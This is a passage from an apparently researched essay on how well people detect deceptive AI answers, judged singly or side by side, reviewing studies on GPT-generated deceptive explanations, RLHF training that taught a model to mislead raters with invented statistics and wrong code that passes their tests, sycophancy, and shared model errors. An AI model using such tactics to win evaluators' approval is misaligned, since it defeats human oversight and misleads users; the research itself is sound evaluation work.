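Still, the cues cannot be the whole problem, because people sometimes do better by using fewer of them. Verschuere and colleagues (2023) told some judges to rely only on how detailed a statement was. These judges were better at telling lies from truths than judges who could use any cues they liked. Both groups had the same details available, so the judges without the rule must have missed them or given too much weight to less useful impressions. *Does Biasing Nonverbal Information Deteriorate* (2024) describes the difficulty as choosing which of many accessible cues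 to consider and how to combine them into a verdict.

Older training experiments support the same idea. The National Academies' *Hiding and Detecting Deception* describes a method called inference training, in which observers learned which cues were relevant and followed a set procedure for combining them. This significantly improved their accuracy. Feedback on past judgements did not help, because people tended to pick out evidence that supported their first impression and became more confident in it. Inference training depends on knowing which cues are valid, and the researchers had identified theirs earlier in the same project.

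Caso and colleagues' observers had a much vaguer task. They had to watch for any deviation, including in body language, which is usually a weak sign of lying. A more promising test would show observers a comparable true statement and have them compare one thing, such as the number of spatial details. I expect this to work better than a general instruction to look for differences, but probably only modestly, because the kind of detail that matters seems to vary between experiments.

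### From human liars to AI text

Visible nerves can mislead judges, so it matters less than one might think that a chatbot has no body to show them. Bond and DePaulo argue that people stereotype liars as tormented and fidgety, and that this stereotype is mostly visual. When judges watched speakers on video without sound, they believed 54.44% of unmotivated speakers but only 46.84% of those with a special reason to want to be believed. Motivation had no effect on how truthful the speakers sounded. People who badly want to be believed look like liars even when they are honest, and raters who only read text at least avoid being misled by their appearance.

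A chatbot's written answer also lacks some of the signs that help people catch human liars. According to the National Academies, highly motivated liars were easier to catch when judges could see them, but were quite successful when judges had only their words. Across 24 experimental comparisons, Bond and DePaulo found that judges were slightly worse at telling lies from truths when the statements were planned. A chatbot's answer is more like a prepared written statement than a suspect's improvised reply.

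The evidence on detail applies poorly to chatbots. A person who invents an afternoon has to make up where things were and what happened next, and remember each detail later. Human liars also tend to avoid details that an investigator could check. A chatbot has no experience to recall, whether its account is true or false, and it can add detail with almost no extra work. Anyone can ask it to rewrite a false account with more places, times and sounds, and the result will have the features that coders associate with honest people. A rater who followed Verschuere and colleagues' rule could trust the lie because of those added details.

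Even without such a rewrite, the amount of detail is a poor guide to which answer about the anxiety supplement is deceptive. The two answers would nearly tie on a count of details, because only the deceptive one gives a timescale and only the honest one mentions the larger trial. The trial's null result is the one detail that matters, because it is evidence against the supplement working.

Baselines also work only if lying is a different activity from telling the truth and so leaves traces in the speaker's behaviour. That is a reasonable assumption for someone hiding a murder, but it is much less certain for a chatbot, which may produce misleading and accurate answers in the same way. An honest answer from the same chatbot may then be identical in style to the misleading one, so looking for differences in style would not help people detect the deception.

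However, comparable baselines are far easier to get from a chatbot than from a suspect. An evaluator can ask the same model about another supplement for which the evidence is well known, with the same wording and apparent stakes. If the model's answer about that supplement gives the size of each trial and mentions the ones that found nothing, but its answer about the anxiety supplement does neither, a rater has a specific reason to ask what the second answer left out. Comparing how the model reports evidence could reveal an omission that counting spatial details would not. This idea is untested, and it would fail with a model that leaves out null results everywhere.

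Many users also have a baseline, because they consult the same chatbot every day. If they respond to it as judges respond to familiar speakers, a history of good answers will make them more willing to believe a bad one. The human studies support this only indirectly, since watching a stranger a few times is different from relying on a chatbot for a year. But the risk is greatest for the people who feel best able to tell when the chatbot is wrong.

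An honest answer to the same question avoids several of these problems. It matches the suspect answer in topic and stakes, which even the best human baselines only approximate. It can also contain the fact missing from the suspect answer, which a human baseline never can, because a speaker's honest account of his morning doesn't cover what he did that afternoon.

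## The same AI answers rated alone and ranked together

An honest answer can supply what a deceptive one leaves out only if the rater sees both. In two experiments on misleading AI text, people judged one answer at a time, which gives an idea of how well they do without a comparison. In a third experiment, each person rated AI answers one at a time and then ranked those same answers together, which is closer to a direct test of whether comparison helps.

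### Deceptive explanations, one at a time

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 people to judge news headlines with help from an AI system that was wrong about half the time. For each of 20 headlines, participants gave a rating from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's feedback, and could then revise their rating. About half of the participants got only a label, such as "This is FALSE". The others also got an explanation, which GPT-3, an early large language model, had written by completing the sentence "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because...". An explanation counted as deceptive if it argued for the wrong label. Participants learned only at the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive.

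A wrong label alone raised ratings of false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered ratings of true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised ratings of false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered ratings of true ones by another 0.72. It was therefore easier to make people doubt a true headline than believe a false one. If the same holds for chatbot answers, a deceptive answer shown beside an honest one could do harm just by making readers doubt the honest one.

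After a deceptive explanation, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more than other participants did. Scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people stop to question their first impulse, made no significant difference.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not preregistered this comparison, and the rating scale may explain part of the difference. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point if the AI confirms it, but down three if the AI disputes it. If most participants' initial ratings were already on the correct side of the scale, honest explanations had less room to change them.

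Some deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning they would not establish the label even if true. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The AI said this was true because the organisation had announced a bus tour. Readers can see without outside knowledge that a bus tour doesn't confirm the headline. Across the false headlines, ratings were 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (p = 0.02), so bad logic seems to have made the deception less effective.

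For true headlines, ratings were 0.31 points lower with invalid explanations, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). But a deceptive explanation of a true headline argues that the headline is false, so a lower rating means the deception worked better. Danry and colleagues conclude that a false claim needs a logical argument to convince people, while even a bad argument can make them doubt a true one. Alternatively, a muddled explanation may make people doubt the headline whatever the explanation argues. In that case, the result for false headlines would not show that anyone noticed the flaw.

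The experiment used 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity. They form 28 mixed pairs that could be compared side by side, but participants never saw both explanations for a headline together.

Anyone who reuses the material should check the labels first. The preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), also covers a set of trivia statements, and one of its printed examples is mislabeled. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. The headline results don't depend on this item, but the researchers prepared both sets the same way.

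### Raters who approved more wrong answers

Danry and colleagues asked a model for deceptive text. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues report that training can produce such text without anyone asking for it. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect people's judgements of answers, train a "reward model" to predict them, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters approve answers that merely sound right, the chatbot may learn to give convincing answers even when they are wrong.

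In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters saw the passage, the question, both answers and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. Raters saw only one model's output for each question, so these were single judgements. Wen and colleagues compared raters' verdicts on outputs from before and after RLHF.

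| Task | Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, after RLHF | All verdicts in error, before RLHF | All verdicts in error, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate over the same period. With the reward model built for the reading task, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. In the bell-curve model, this suggests a negative d′, meaning that wrong answers look more trustworthy than right ones. The raters' accuracy of 41.5% is slightly below the 44% that the bell-curve model gives for an unbiased single judgement with the hypothetical d′ of −0.30.

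The raters put slightly more effort into checking programs from the trained model, spending longer on them and writing more tests, but the faults they usually looked for had become rarer. Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After RLHF, the model argued more consistently and supported some of its arguments with invented statistics that raters found convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a rater wrote.

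One of the reward models was trained on side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and pick the better one. Raters' approval of wrong answers rose about as much with this reward model as with the one built for the task. At first sight, paired preferences appear to have done nothing to keep misleading answers out.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll give a less alarming explanation. They found that the training code cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being right. Under these conditions, the model being trained could do little except guess and argue well for its guess.

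Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was gaining reward by being less truthful. When they cut the passage again, accuracy dropped to around chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They didn't rerun the programming task, where the code had cut about 30% of the problem descriptions, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there.

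A version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that many developers have to shorten inputs and that raters with little time cannot check a long document either. They maintain that the deception was unintended but concede that intention is a matter of degree.

The critics have the stronger case about what ordinary RLHF does, because a model that isn't given the evidence can't learn to use it, and most developers would fix that if they noticed. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and their criticism leaves its results largely intact. Whatever made the answers persuasive, raters who had the whole passage approved many more of the wrong ones. Training that rewards plausibility but cannot reward truth also produces answers that are deceptive in the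 sense used here. Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore good evidence of how badly single judgements can fail, but not of how often chatbots in normal use are this misleading.

### Raters who know what to look for

Both experiments put people on the lookout for errors, which everyday readers of AI material often aren't. This difference may affect how well people detect deepfakes, which are videos that AI has generated or altered. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports that viewers who were not looking for fakes were right 51% of the time, compared with 66% in earlier work by Groh and colleagues, whose participants knew that some videos were fake. Other differences between the studies could explain part of the gap, and warning people about human liars mostly changes how suspicious they are without making them more accurate. Even alert viewers may struggle, since *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*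 (2026) cites later work in which unaided people performed close to chance under conditions like those online.

Groh and colleagues also showed viewers an algorithm's verdict. According to *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), participants labelled twenty items one at a time, then saw the verdict on each and could change their answer. *Diverse Misinformation* gives an accuracy of 73% with this help, compared with 66% for people alone and 65% for the algorithm alone. The verdicts therefore helped even though the algorithm was no more accurate than the viewers, presumably because the two made different mistakes. A reader who compares an AI answer with an unlabelled honest one gets no such verdict.

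With text, the choice of raters also matters. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate machine-written text, cites Karpinska and colleagues (2021), who needed experts, in their case English teachers, to tell human writing from machine writing. It also cites Clark and colleagues (2021), who found that paid online raters tend to judge generated text more by its form than its content.

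### Eleven headline suggestions

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, compared separate ratings with rankings. At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, they asked 99 people to imagine being reporters who needed help with a headline. Participants read a snippet from an article, then saw 11 responses one at a time. Each response suggested a headline, and most explained how the assistant had chosen it. For each response, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether it made sense, whether it helped them decide, and how much they agreed with "I trust this assistant."

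They then ranked some of the responses by trustworthiness in three groups, and repeated the whole procedure with a second snippet. GPT-3.5, a predecessor of today's chatbots, generated the responses. For the deceptive ones, the researchers told it to suggest a headline and then give "a completely fake explanation" that differed from the logic it had followed. Other responses gave an ordinary explanation, either before or after the headline. One gave no explanation but began with a phrase the researchers had added by hand, "After thinking deeply and considering a wide range of possibilities".

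When participants rated the responses one at a time, their ratings of trust (p = 0.60), sense (p = 0.86), and usefulness (p = 0.92) did not differ significantly by response type. They rated almost everything highly, with averages close to 4 out of 5.

The differences between responses were much clearer in the rankings. Participants ranked fake explanations below ordinary ones, whether or not the model had seen earlier headlines by the same journalist. In the group without those earlier headlines, every difference was highly significant (p ≤ 6.3 × 10⁻⁸) except the one between ordinary explanations that came before the headline and those that came after it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may be able to identify misleading responses when they can compare them, but are poor at catching deception in a single response.

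### What the rankings may have picked up

The results don't establish that reading, because Sharma and colleagues asked participants about their preferences and didn't ask which explanation was fake. When participants described what had made responses less trustworthy, they mentioned irrelevant information, metaphors, restating the task and claims to have thought "long and deeply". These complaints concern form and relevance, much as the finding by Clark and colleagues would suggest. In the version with earlier headlines, the fake explanation drew on randomly chosen articles, so it could easily have looked irrelevant without looking dishonest. Each prompt also produced its own headline, and some participants may have ranked a response lower because they disliked the headline.

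Even a very careful participant would have had little to check, because the fake explanations misdescribed how the model had chosen a headline, and a reader cannot verify that from the article or another response. The ordinary explanations may also have been inaccurate, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, since a model's account of its own reasoning is not always true. The rankings therefore compared explanations the model was told to fake with ones it was not told to fake, rather than known deception with known truth.

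Participants also ranked the fake explanation above the response that merely claimed careful thought. That claim had no basis either, because the researchers had added it to a headline that the model wrote without being told to think carefully. Participants therefore placed more trust in the more detailed of two false accounts, even though they trusted the fake explanation less than an ordinary one. One would expect this if people were ranking the quality of the explanations, but it is hard to explain if they were mainly spotting deception.

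Another problem is that a ranking forces people to express differences that a rating scale lets them ignore. A participant who finds one response slightly more trustworthy than another may give both a 4, but has to rank one above the other.

The forced-choice formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose that ordinary explanations seem only 0.15 standard deviations more trustworthy than fake ones, and that a participant's two impressions correlate at 0.95 because they depend mostly on how trusting that person is. The participant would then rank the ordinary explanation above the fake one 68% of the time. If the same impressions were compared between two different people, the ordinary explanation would seem more trustworthy only 54% of the time. The regression that Sharma and colleagues used on the ratings should remove some of the differences between people, but it can't recover a preference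 that is lost when someone gives both responses a 4.

The differences in ranking are unlikely to be due to chance. The tests treat the ranks as independent, but one response can move up only if another moves down, so the p-values are somewhat too small. Correcting for this would not come close to removing differences this strong. But a small p-value shows only that participants preferred ordinary explanations fairly consistently, and is a poor measure of how much more they trusted them.

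Everyone rated the responses before ranking them, so they had already read each fake explanation once, along with ten other responses to the same snippet, when they ranked it. A second reading might have exposed its weaknesses even without comparison. The wording also changed between the two tasks, from trust in "this assistant" to the trustworthiness of the responses.

Participants rated the responses one at a time, but by the eleventh they could remember the previous ten. The ratings still showed no significant differences between types. If comparison did help, having seen the alternatives earlier was apparently not enough, and people needed either to see them together or to choose between them. The experiment cannot separate these two possibilities.

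The study does show that nearly identical ratings are weak evidence that people see no difference between answers. An evaluator who relied on the ratings alone would have concluded that fake explanations did not reduce trust in an assistant. But the ratings may be the better guide to how ordinary users respond. As Sharma and colleagues point out, chatbots usually show one response at a time, and people may not act on a slight difference in trust unless they have to choose.

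None of these experiments asked people to find the deception while changing only whether they saw answers alone or side by side. The headlines that Danry and colleagues used would suit such a test better than invented accounts of how a model picked a headline, because many of the accompanying explanations make claims about the world that a reader can question. Some participants would see only the deceptive explanation and others would see it beside the honest one, and no one would have read either before.

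## Where the second answer comes from and what a contradiction reveals

In an experiment that shows people an honest answer beside a deceptive one, the researchers make sure the honest one is right. In everyday use, the second answer has to come from somewhere, and it may contain the same error as the first. Even when it doesn't, the reader has to work out which answer to believe.

### One disputed fact

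Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested a claim that Joe Torre managed the New York Yankees to four World Series titles and ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. They had GPT-3.5 write one explanation of why the claim was true and another of why it was false. Both explanations were fluent, cited Wikipedia and gave Torre 2,326 wins. The first ranked him third, while the second correctly ranked him fifth.

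A reader who sees only the first explanation has at least four things to check (his job, the titles, the wins and the ranking) and no reason to start with the ranking. The second explanation provides that reason by contradicting the first on the ranking, although the points on which they agree could still be wrong. Checking the ranking against a list of managers by number of wins takes a few seconds and resolves the contradiction.

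Without such a list, the reader knows that at least one explanation is wrong but not which one. A baseball fan might remember the ranking, but anyone else has to judge by the writing, and "fifth, not third" sounds like a careful correction whether or not it is true. Some readers in Si and colleagues' study believed the false explanation.

A contradiction between two answers warns the reader of a possible error and shows which point to check. Raters in a forced choice don't need the warning, and knowing which point to check helps only those who know something about it or can look it up. The warning matters more in everyday use, though few of the pairs people saw would contain a deceptive answer.

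### What readers do with a contradiction

Many people accept an answer even when it contradicts itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave each of 308 people eight difficult factual questions and an AI response to each one. Half of the responses were wrong. The researchers created these by asking GPT-4o to justify the wrong answer, which makes them deceptive in the sense used here. Three of the 12 wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

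Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. When a wrong answer came with no explanation, they agreed about 73% of the time. The contradictions therefore did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of an explanation. This is uncertain, because the three questions with contradictory explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

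Half of the responses came with links to real and mostly accurate sources, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Careful people probably open more links, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. A second answer that disagreed with the first might lead more people to open the sources, but Kim, Vaughan and colleagues showed only one response per question.

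In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) studied contradictions between answers. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany, and both gave similar supporting details about the country's universities. Participants could not search for the answer. They answered three questions about the passages and rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale.

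When passages contradicted each other, ratings of the AI fell by 0.16 standard deviations and scores on the three questions rose by 0.13, after adjustments for factors such as the share of correct passages and whether a wrong one came first. But the raw average scores were similar. In separate analyses, scores improved with two passages but not with three. Some participants who saw three went with the majority.

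Lee and colleagues call these scores comprehension, but the scores also rose with the share of correct passages, so they partly measure whether participants ended up with the right answer. Since participants couldn't look anything up, a contradiction could help only by making them read more carefully or rely more on what they already knew. Some participants said they chose the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent.

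Lee and colleagues also recorded how often people gave up their initial answer. When every passage gave the same answer and it differed from the participant's own, 54 of 57 participants (95%) adopted it. When three passages split two to one, 27 of 38 participants (71%) who had started with a wrong answer switched to a correct majority answer, and 11 of 16 (69%) who had started with the right answer switched to a wrong majority answer. One dissenting passage seems to have made people less willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, with no clear improvement in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The groups are small, and the experiment used only one question.

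### Explanations for and against a claim

Si and colleagues came closer to testing mixed pairs. They asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to judge 20 claims as true or false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw a single explanation from GPT-3.5, which included its verdict and was right for 78% of the claims. A third saw explanations for and against each claim side by side, without a verdict on which was right. The other two groups saw ten Wikipedia passages, either alone or with the single explanation.

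| What participants saw | Accuracy when the single explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Single explanation | 87% | 35% | 61% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% | 64.5% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 66.5% |
| Passages and single explanation | 87% | 43% | 65% |

Seeing both sides protected many people from a wrong explanation, but it also led some to reject a correct one. By these figures, seeing both sides works better than seeing a single explanation only if the single explanation is wrong more than 40% of the time. GPT-3.5's explanations were wrong for 22% of the claims, so people would usually have done better with a single explanation.

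The last column suits a comparison with mixed pairs because it weights right and wrong explanations equally. People agreed with a single explanation 87% of the time when it was right and 65% when it was wrong, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.74. An unbiased reader with that sensitivity would be right 64% of the time on single explanations, and the forced-choice formula predicts 70% for pairs. The group that saw both sides scored 64.5%. Removing truth bias could therefore explain the whole gain, and there is no sign that the contradictions added information.

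This calculation is rough because groups of 16 are too small to distinguish 64% from 70%. The false explanations also differed between formats. In the single format they were GPT-3.5's own mistakes, but for the pairs Si and colleagues told it to argue for the wrong side, and the resulting explanations may have been more persuasive.

The reasons participants gave also suggest that they did little checking. In the group that saw both sides, participants compared how convincing the two explanations were in 41.8% of their reasons. In another 26.9%, they noted that both sides had reached the same answer, which happened because GPT-3.5 sometimes conceded the point it was supposed to dispute. Newer models would probably make that mistake less often. Unlike debaters, the two sides also could not rebut each other.

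### A second answer from a model

Asking the same model again is the easiest way to get a second answer, but the two answers often share errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of small models on numerical estimation questions, errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.73 to 0.91, depending on the set of questions, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from different models. A second answer can therefore expose a random error but will usually repeat the model's consistent errors. Lee and colleagues generated 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers by repeating a question, rephrasing it or asking whether the first answer was correct. The most common difference within pairs was in wording alone.

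Getting the second answer from the same model is an especially poor way to expose sycophancy. If a user's message says she believes in the anxiety supplement, a second answer to that message will probably flatter her too. Removing her opinion from the message might produce a more honest answer, but someone would have to suspect flattery first.

A second answer from a different model is more independent than one from the same model, but different models still often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, where most questions had more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared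 more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern among models that judge which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The errors of a leading model and an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, correlated at only 0.07. The open-weight judges were also less accurate, so they would disagree with a correct answer more often.

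These figures don't directly give the chance that a second model will repeat a particular error, because the second model may get the question right. Suppose it is wrong on half of the questions that the first model gets wrong, and that their wrong answers match 60% of the time. It would then repeat 30% of the first model's errors, contradict 20% with a different wrong answer, and correct the remaining 50%. A reader would see a contradiction in 70% of these cases, but in two-sevenths of those contradictions, both answers would be wrong.

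Adding more models helps only if someone pays attention to the minority answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so in about nine out of ten cases where the vote failed, some model had given the right answer. Showing a reader the disagreement could be more useful than taking a majority vote, provided the reader can check the answers.

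Sometimes all the models give the same wrong answer, so comparing them reveals no contradiction. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions, but on none of 530 maths problems. At least four of the six were genuine shared errors. In one, every model gave energy per mole when the question called for energy per gram. Confidence may not expose such errors either. A small exploratory analysis in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

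Some of the measured overlap may come from the test format. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) traces much of the pattern in models' errors across questions to their tendency to pick certain answer letters, which would not affect written answers. It also reports that two large models flagged a small model's errors better than 100 of the small model's own samples did, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

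Choosing a model from another company may be less useful than choosing one that writes differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how similar in structure the responses of 38 models were by testing how well a compression program could use one response to shorten another. Shared errors averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs of models and 0.086 among the least similar, still above the chance level of 0. Shared errors barely varied when the pairs were sorted by differences in meaning instead.

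These studies all measured mistakes, and different models may share deceptions less often than they share mistakes. If one company's training or hidden instructions make its model mislead people about a product, there is no particular reason to expect another company's model to do the same. But if both companies train on ratings from people who like being told they are right, their models may become sycophantic in the same way.

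### Human answers and retrieved sources

An expert could write the second answer, but this is slow, and people have misconceptions too. Lee and colleagues generated their 60 pairs from questions in TruthfulQA, a test of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. A model can learn the same beliefs from human writing. An expert who consults a chatbot may also copy its error. None of the correlations above measure how often a human expert and a model err together.

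A retrieved source gives the reader something to check an answer against. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation from a language model. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check whether the detail was correct, but they had asked the model to justify the detail.

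People accepted 86.5% of the details when they had the model's explanation, 71.5% when they had the full article and 64.7% when they had the paragraphs. Given each group's overall accuracy, these rates imply that people caught about 40% of the errors with the explanation, 74% with the article and 81% with the paragraphs. A second text that only defends the first answer can therefore be worse than no second opinion. When a detail summarised or combined several parts of an article, people were more accurate with the full text than with the explanation, and possibly than with the paragraphs.

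When an answer is based on a set of sources, missing evidence in those sources may both cause an error and keep people from detecting it. Si and colleagues' ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of claims. GPT-3.5, which based its explanations on those passages, was right 80.4% of the time when the evidence was complete and 67.6% when it wasn't. People were also less accurate when evidence was missing.

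### When the misleading answer contradicts nothing

Checking for contradictions doesn't reveal the problem with the answer that cites three trials of the anxiety supplement, because the honest answer describes those trials the same way and only adds a larger one. A reader who notices the addition still has to find out whether the larger trial exists.

That is harder than looking up Torre's ranking, where the same list can confirm either answer. Finding the trial would show that the deceptive answer left it out, but failing to find it would prove little, since the trial might still exist.

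The way people search can also hide an omission. Irons and colleagues selected their paragraphs by searching each article for text that resembled the AI's answer. A similar search based on the three-trials answer would probably return the three small trials and could easily miss the large one. Searching with the honest answer would work better because it mentions the large trial. A second answer doesn't offer this advantage if both answers leave out the same fact.

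Missing details are also common in ordinary answers. In some of Lee and colleagues' 60 pairs, both answers reached the same conclusion but one gave more supporting details. In others, one answer said more about the same details. Most of these differences are probably harmless, so a rater who treated every gap as deception would wrongly label many honest answers deceptive. Lee and colleagues left these differences out of their main experiment, and the experiments by Si and colleagues and by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues used questions whose answers were simply true or false. None of the three studies tested how often readers notice an important omission.

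### Scoring answers without knowing the truth

Peer prediction uses the relationship between answers to score them when nobody knows which is right. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it from methods for getting honest answers from crowds. Several models answer the same question. Another model, the "expert", estimates how likely one of the answers is, before and after reading a second answer. The second answer's score is the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one, averaged over many comparisons. In a single comparison, with natural logarithms, an answer that raises the probability from 10% to 40% scores about 1.39, and one that lowers it from 10% to 5% scores about −0.69.

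The method relies on informed answers being more useful for predicting uninformed ones than the reverse. Someone who knows about all four supplement trials can guess that a careless answer will mention only the three favourable ones. But an answer that mentions only those three gives little help in predicting one that discusses the large fourth trial. Peer prediction should therefore penalise omissions as well as falsehoods.

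Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering is an equilibrium if all the models start with the same expectations, meaning no model can expect a better score by lying while the others are honest. With a large and varied enough set of models, this holds approximately even when their expectations differ. In their experiments, a model that earlier training had made less truthful recovered most of the lost truthfulness when they trained it on scores from an expert about one-sixtieth its size. Ordinary model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size.

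The participants and experts in these experiments were all language models, so the results don't show whether human judges would detect the deception. The proof also defines an honest answer as one that reports what the model believes. If most of the models share a misconception, an answer that repeats it helps the expert predict the other models' answers and can earn a high score.

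## Confident tone, length and polish in paired judgements

Peer prediction needs several models and many comparisons, but a person reading two answers at home has only those answers. If the reader has to choose and can't check the fact on which the answers differ, such as the large supplement trial, even a slight feeling that firm answers come from people who know the subject can decide the choice.

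Length and formatting can influence readers in the same way as a confident tone. Readers can take a long answer as a sign of research and bold headings as a sign of clear thinking. These cues are sometimes right, since a longer answer may be more complete, but they mislead when deceptive answers are longer or more heavily formatted than honest ones.

### Errors that readers miss in confident answers

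In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether tone affects how well people notice mistakes. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the models to sound either cautious, as if they didn't know the topic, or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers checked 300 answers themselves. The figures below exclude refusals.

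| Instruction about tone | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which contained the most. Even if every mark was correct, they caught at most 57% of the faulty cautious answers and 9% of the faulty assertive ones. They had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so with more effort they could presumably have found many of the errors they missed.

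The researchers' figures are rough because they checked only about 60 answers per instruction and, as they acknowledge, were not strictly unbiased. The instructions also changed more than the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors. But that can't explain why crowdworkers marked more errors in them.

Complicated language did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers marked errors in 5.1% of answers written in simple words and 4.4% of those in technical language, which was not a significant difference. However, their general impression of an answer did affect how accurate they thought it was. When Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different question, crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false.

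The crowdworkers saw two answers to each prompt but marked each one separately, so the experiment falls between single and paired judgement. It still gives some idea of how much tone could matter in a forced choice. In the bell-curve model, the difference between marking 7.1% and 2.2% of answers corresponds to about 0.55 standard deviations of suspicion, nearly the same as the 0.54 assumed in the earlier calculation of how persuasive framing could push raters below chance.

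That gap applies when a confident deceptive answer appears beside a cautious honest one. The gap between assertive answers and answers written without instructions about tone is only about 0.30. That would roughly cancel the average d′ of 0.24 from research on human liars and leave raters guessing. The wording of the honest answer may therefore matter as much as the wording of the deceptive one. Both estimates assume that crowdworkers would be as sensitive to tone when choosing between answers as they were when marking them, which nobody has tested.

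### Length and formatting in public votes

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reanalysed the side-by-side votes on Chatbot Arena and found that controlling for length and formatting changed the ranking of models. According to Arena, which runs the site, length had the largest effect of any style factor, and formatting had a much smaller one.

More recent votes suggest a different order. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site with a similar design. Its estimate for each feature accounts for the answer's other measured features and the model that wrote it. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text, relative to the other answer, went with 11.0% higher odds of winning. The figure was 8.3% for length and 16.8% for variety of vocabulary.

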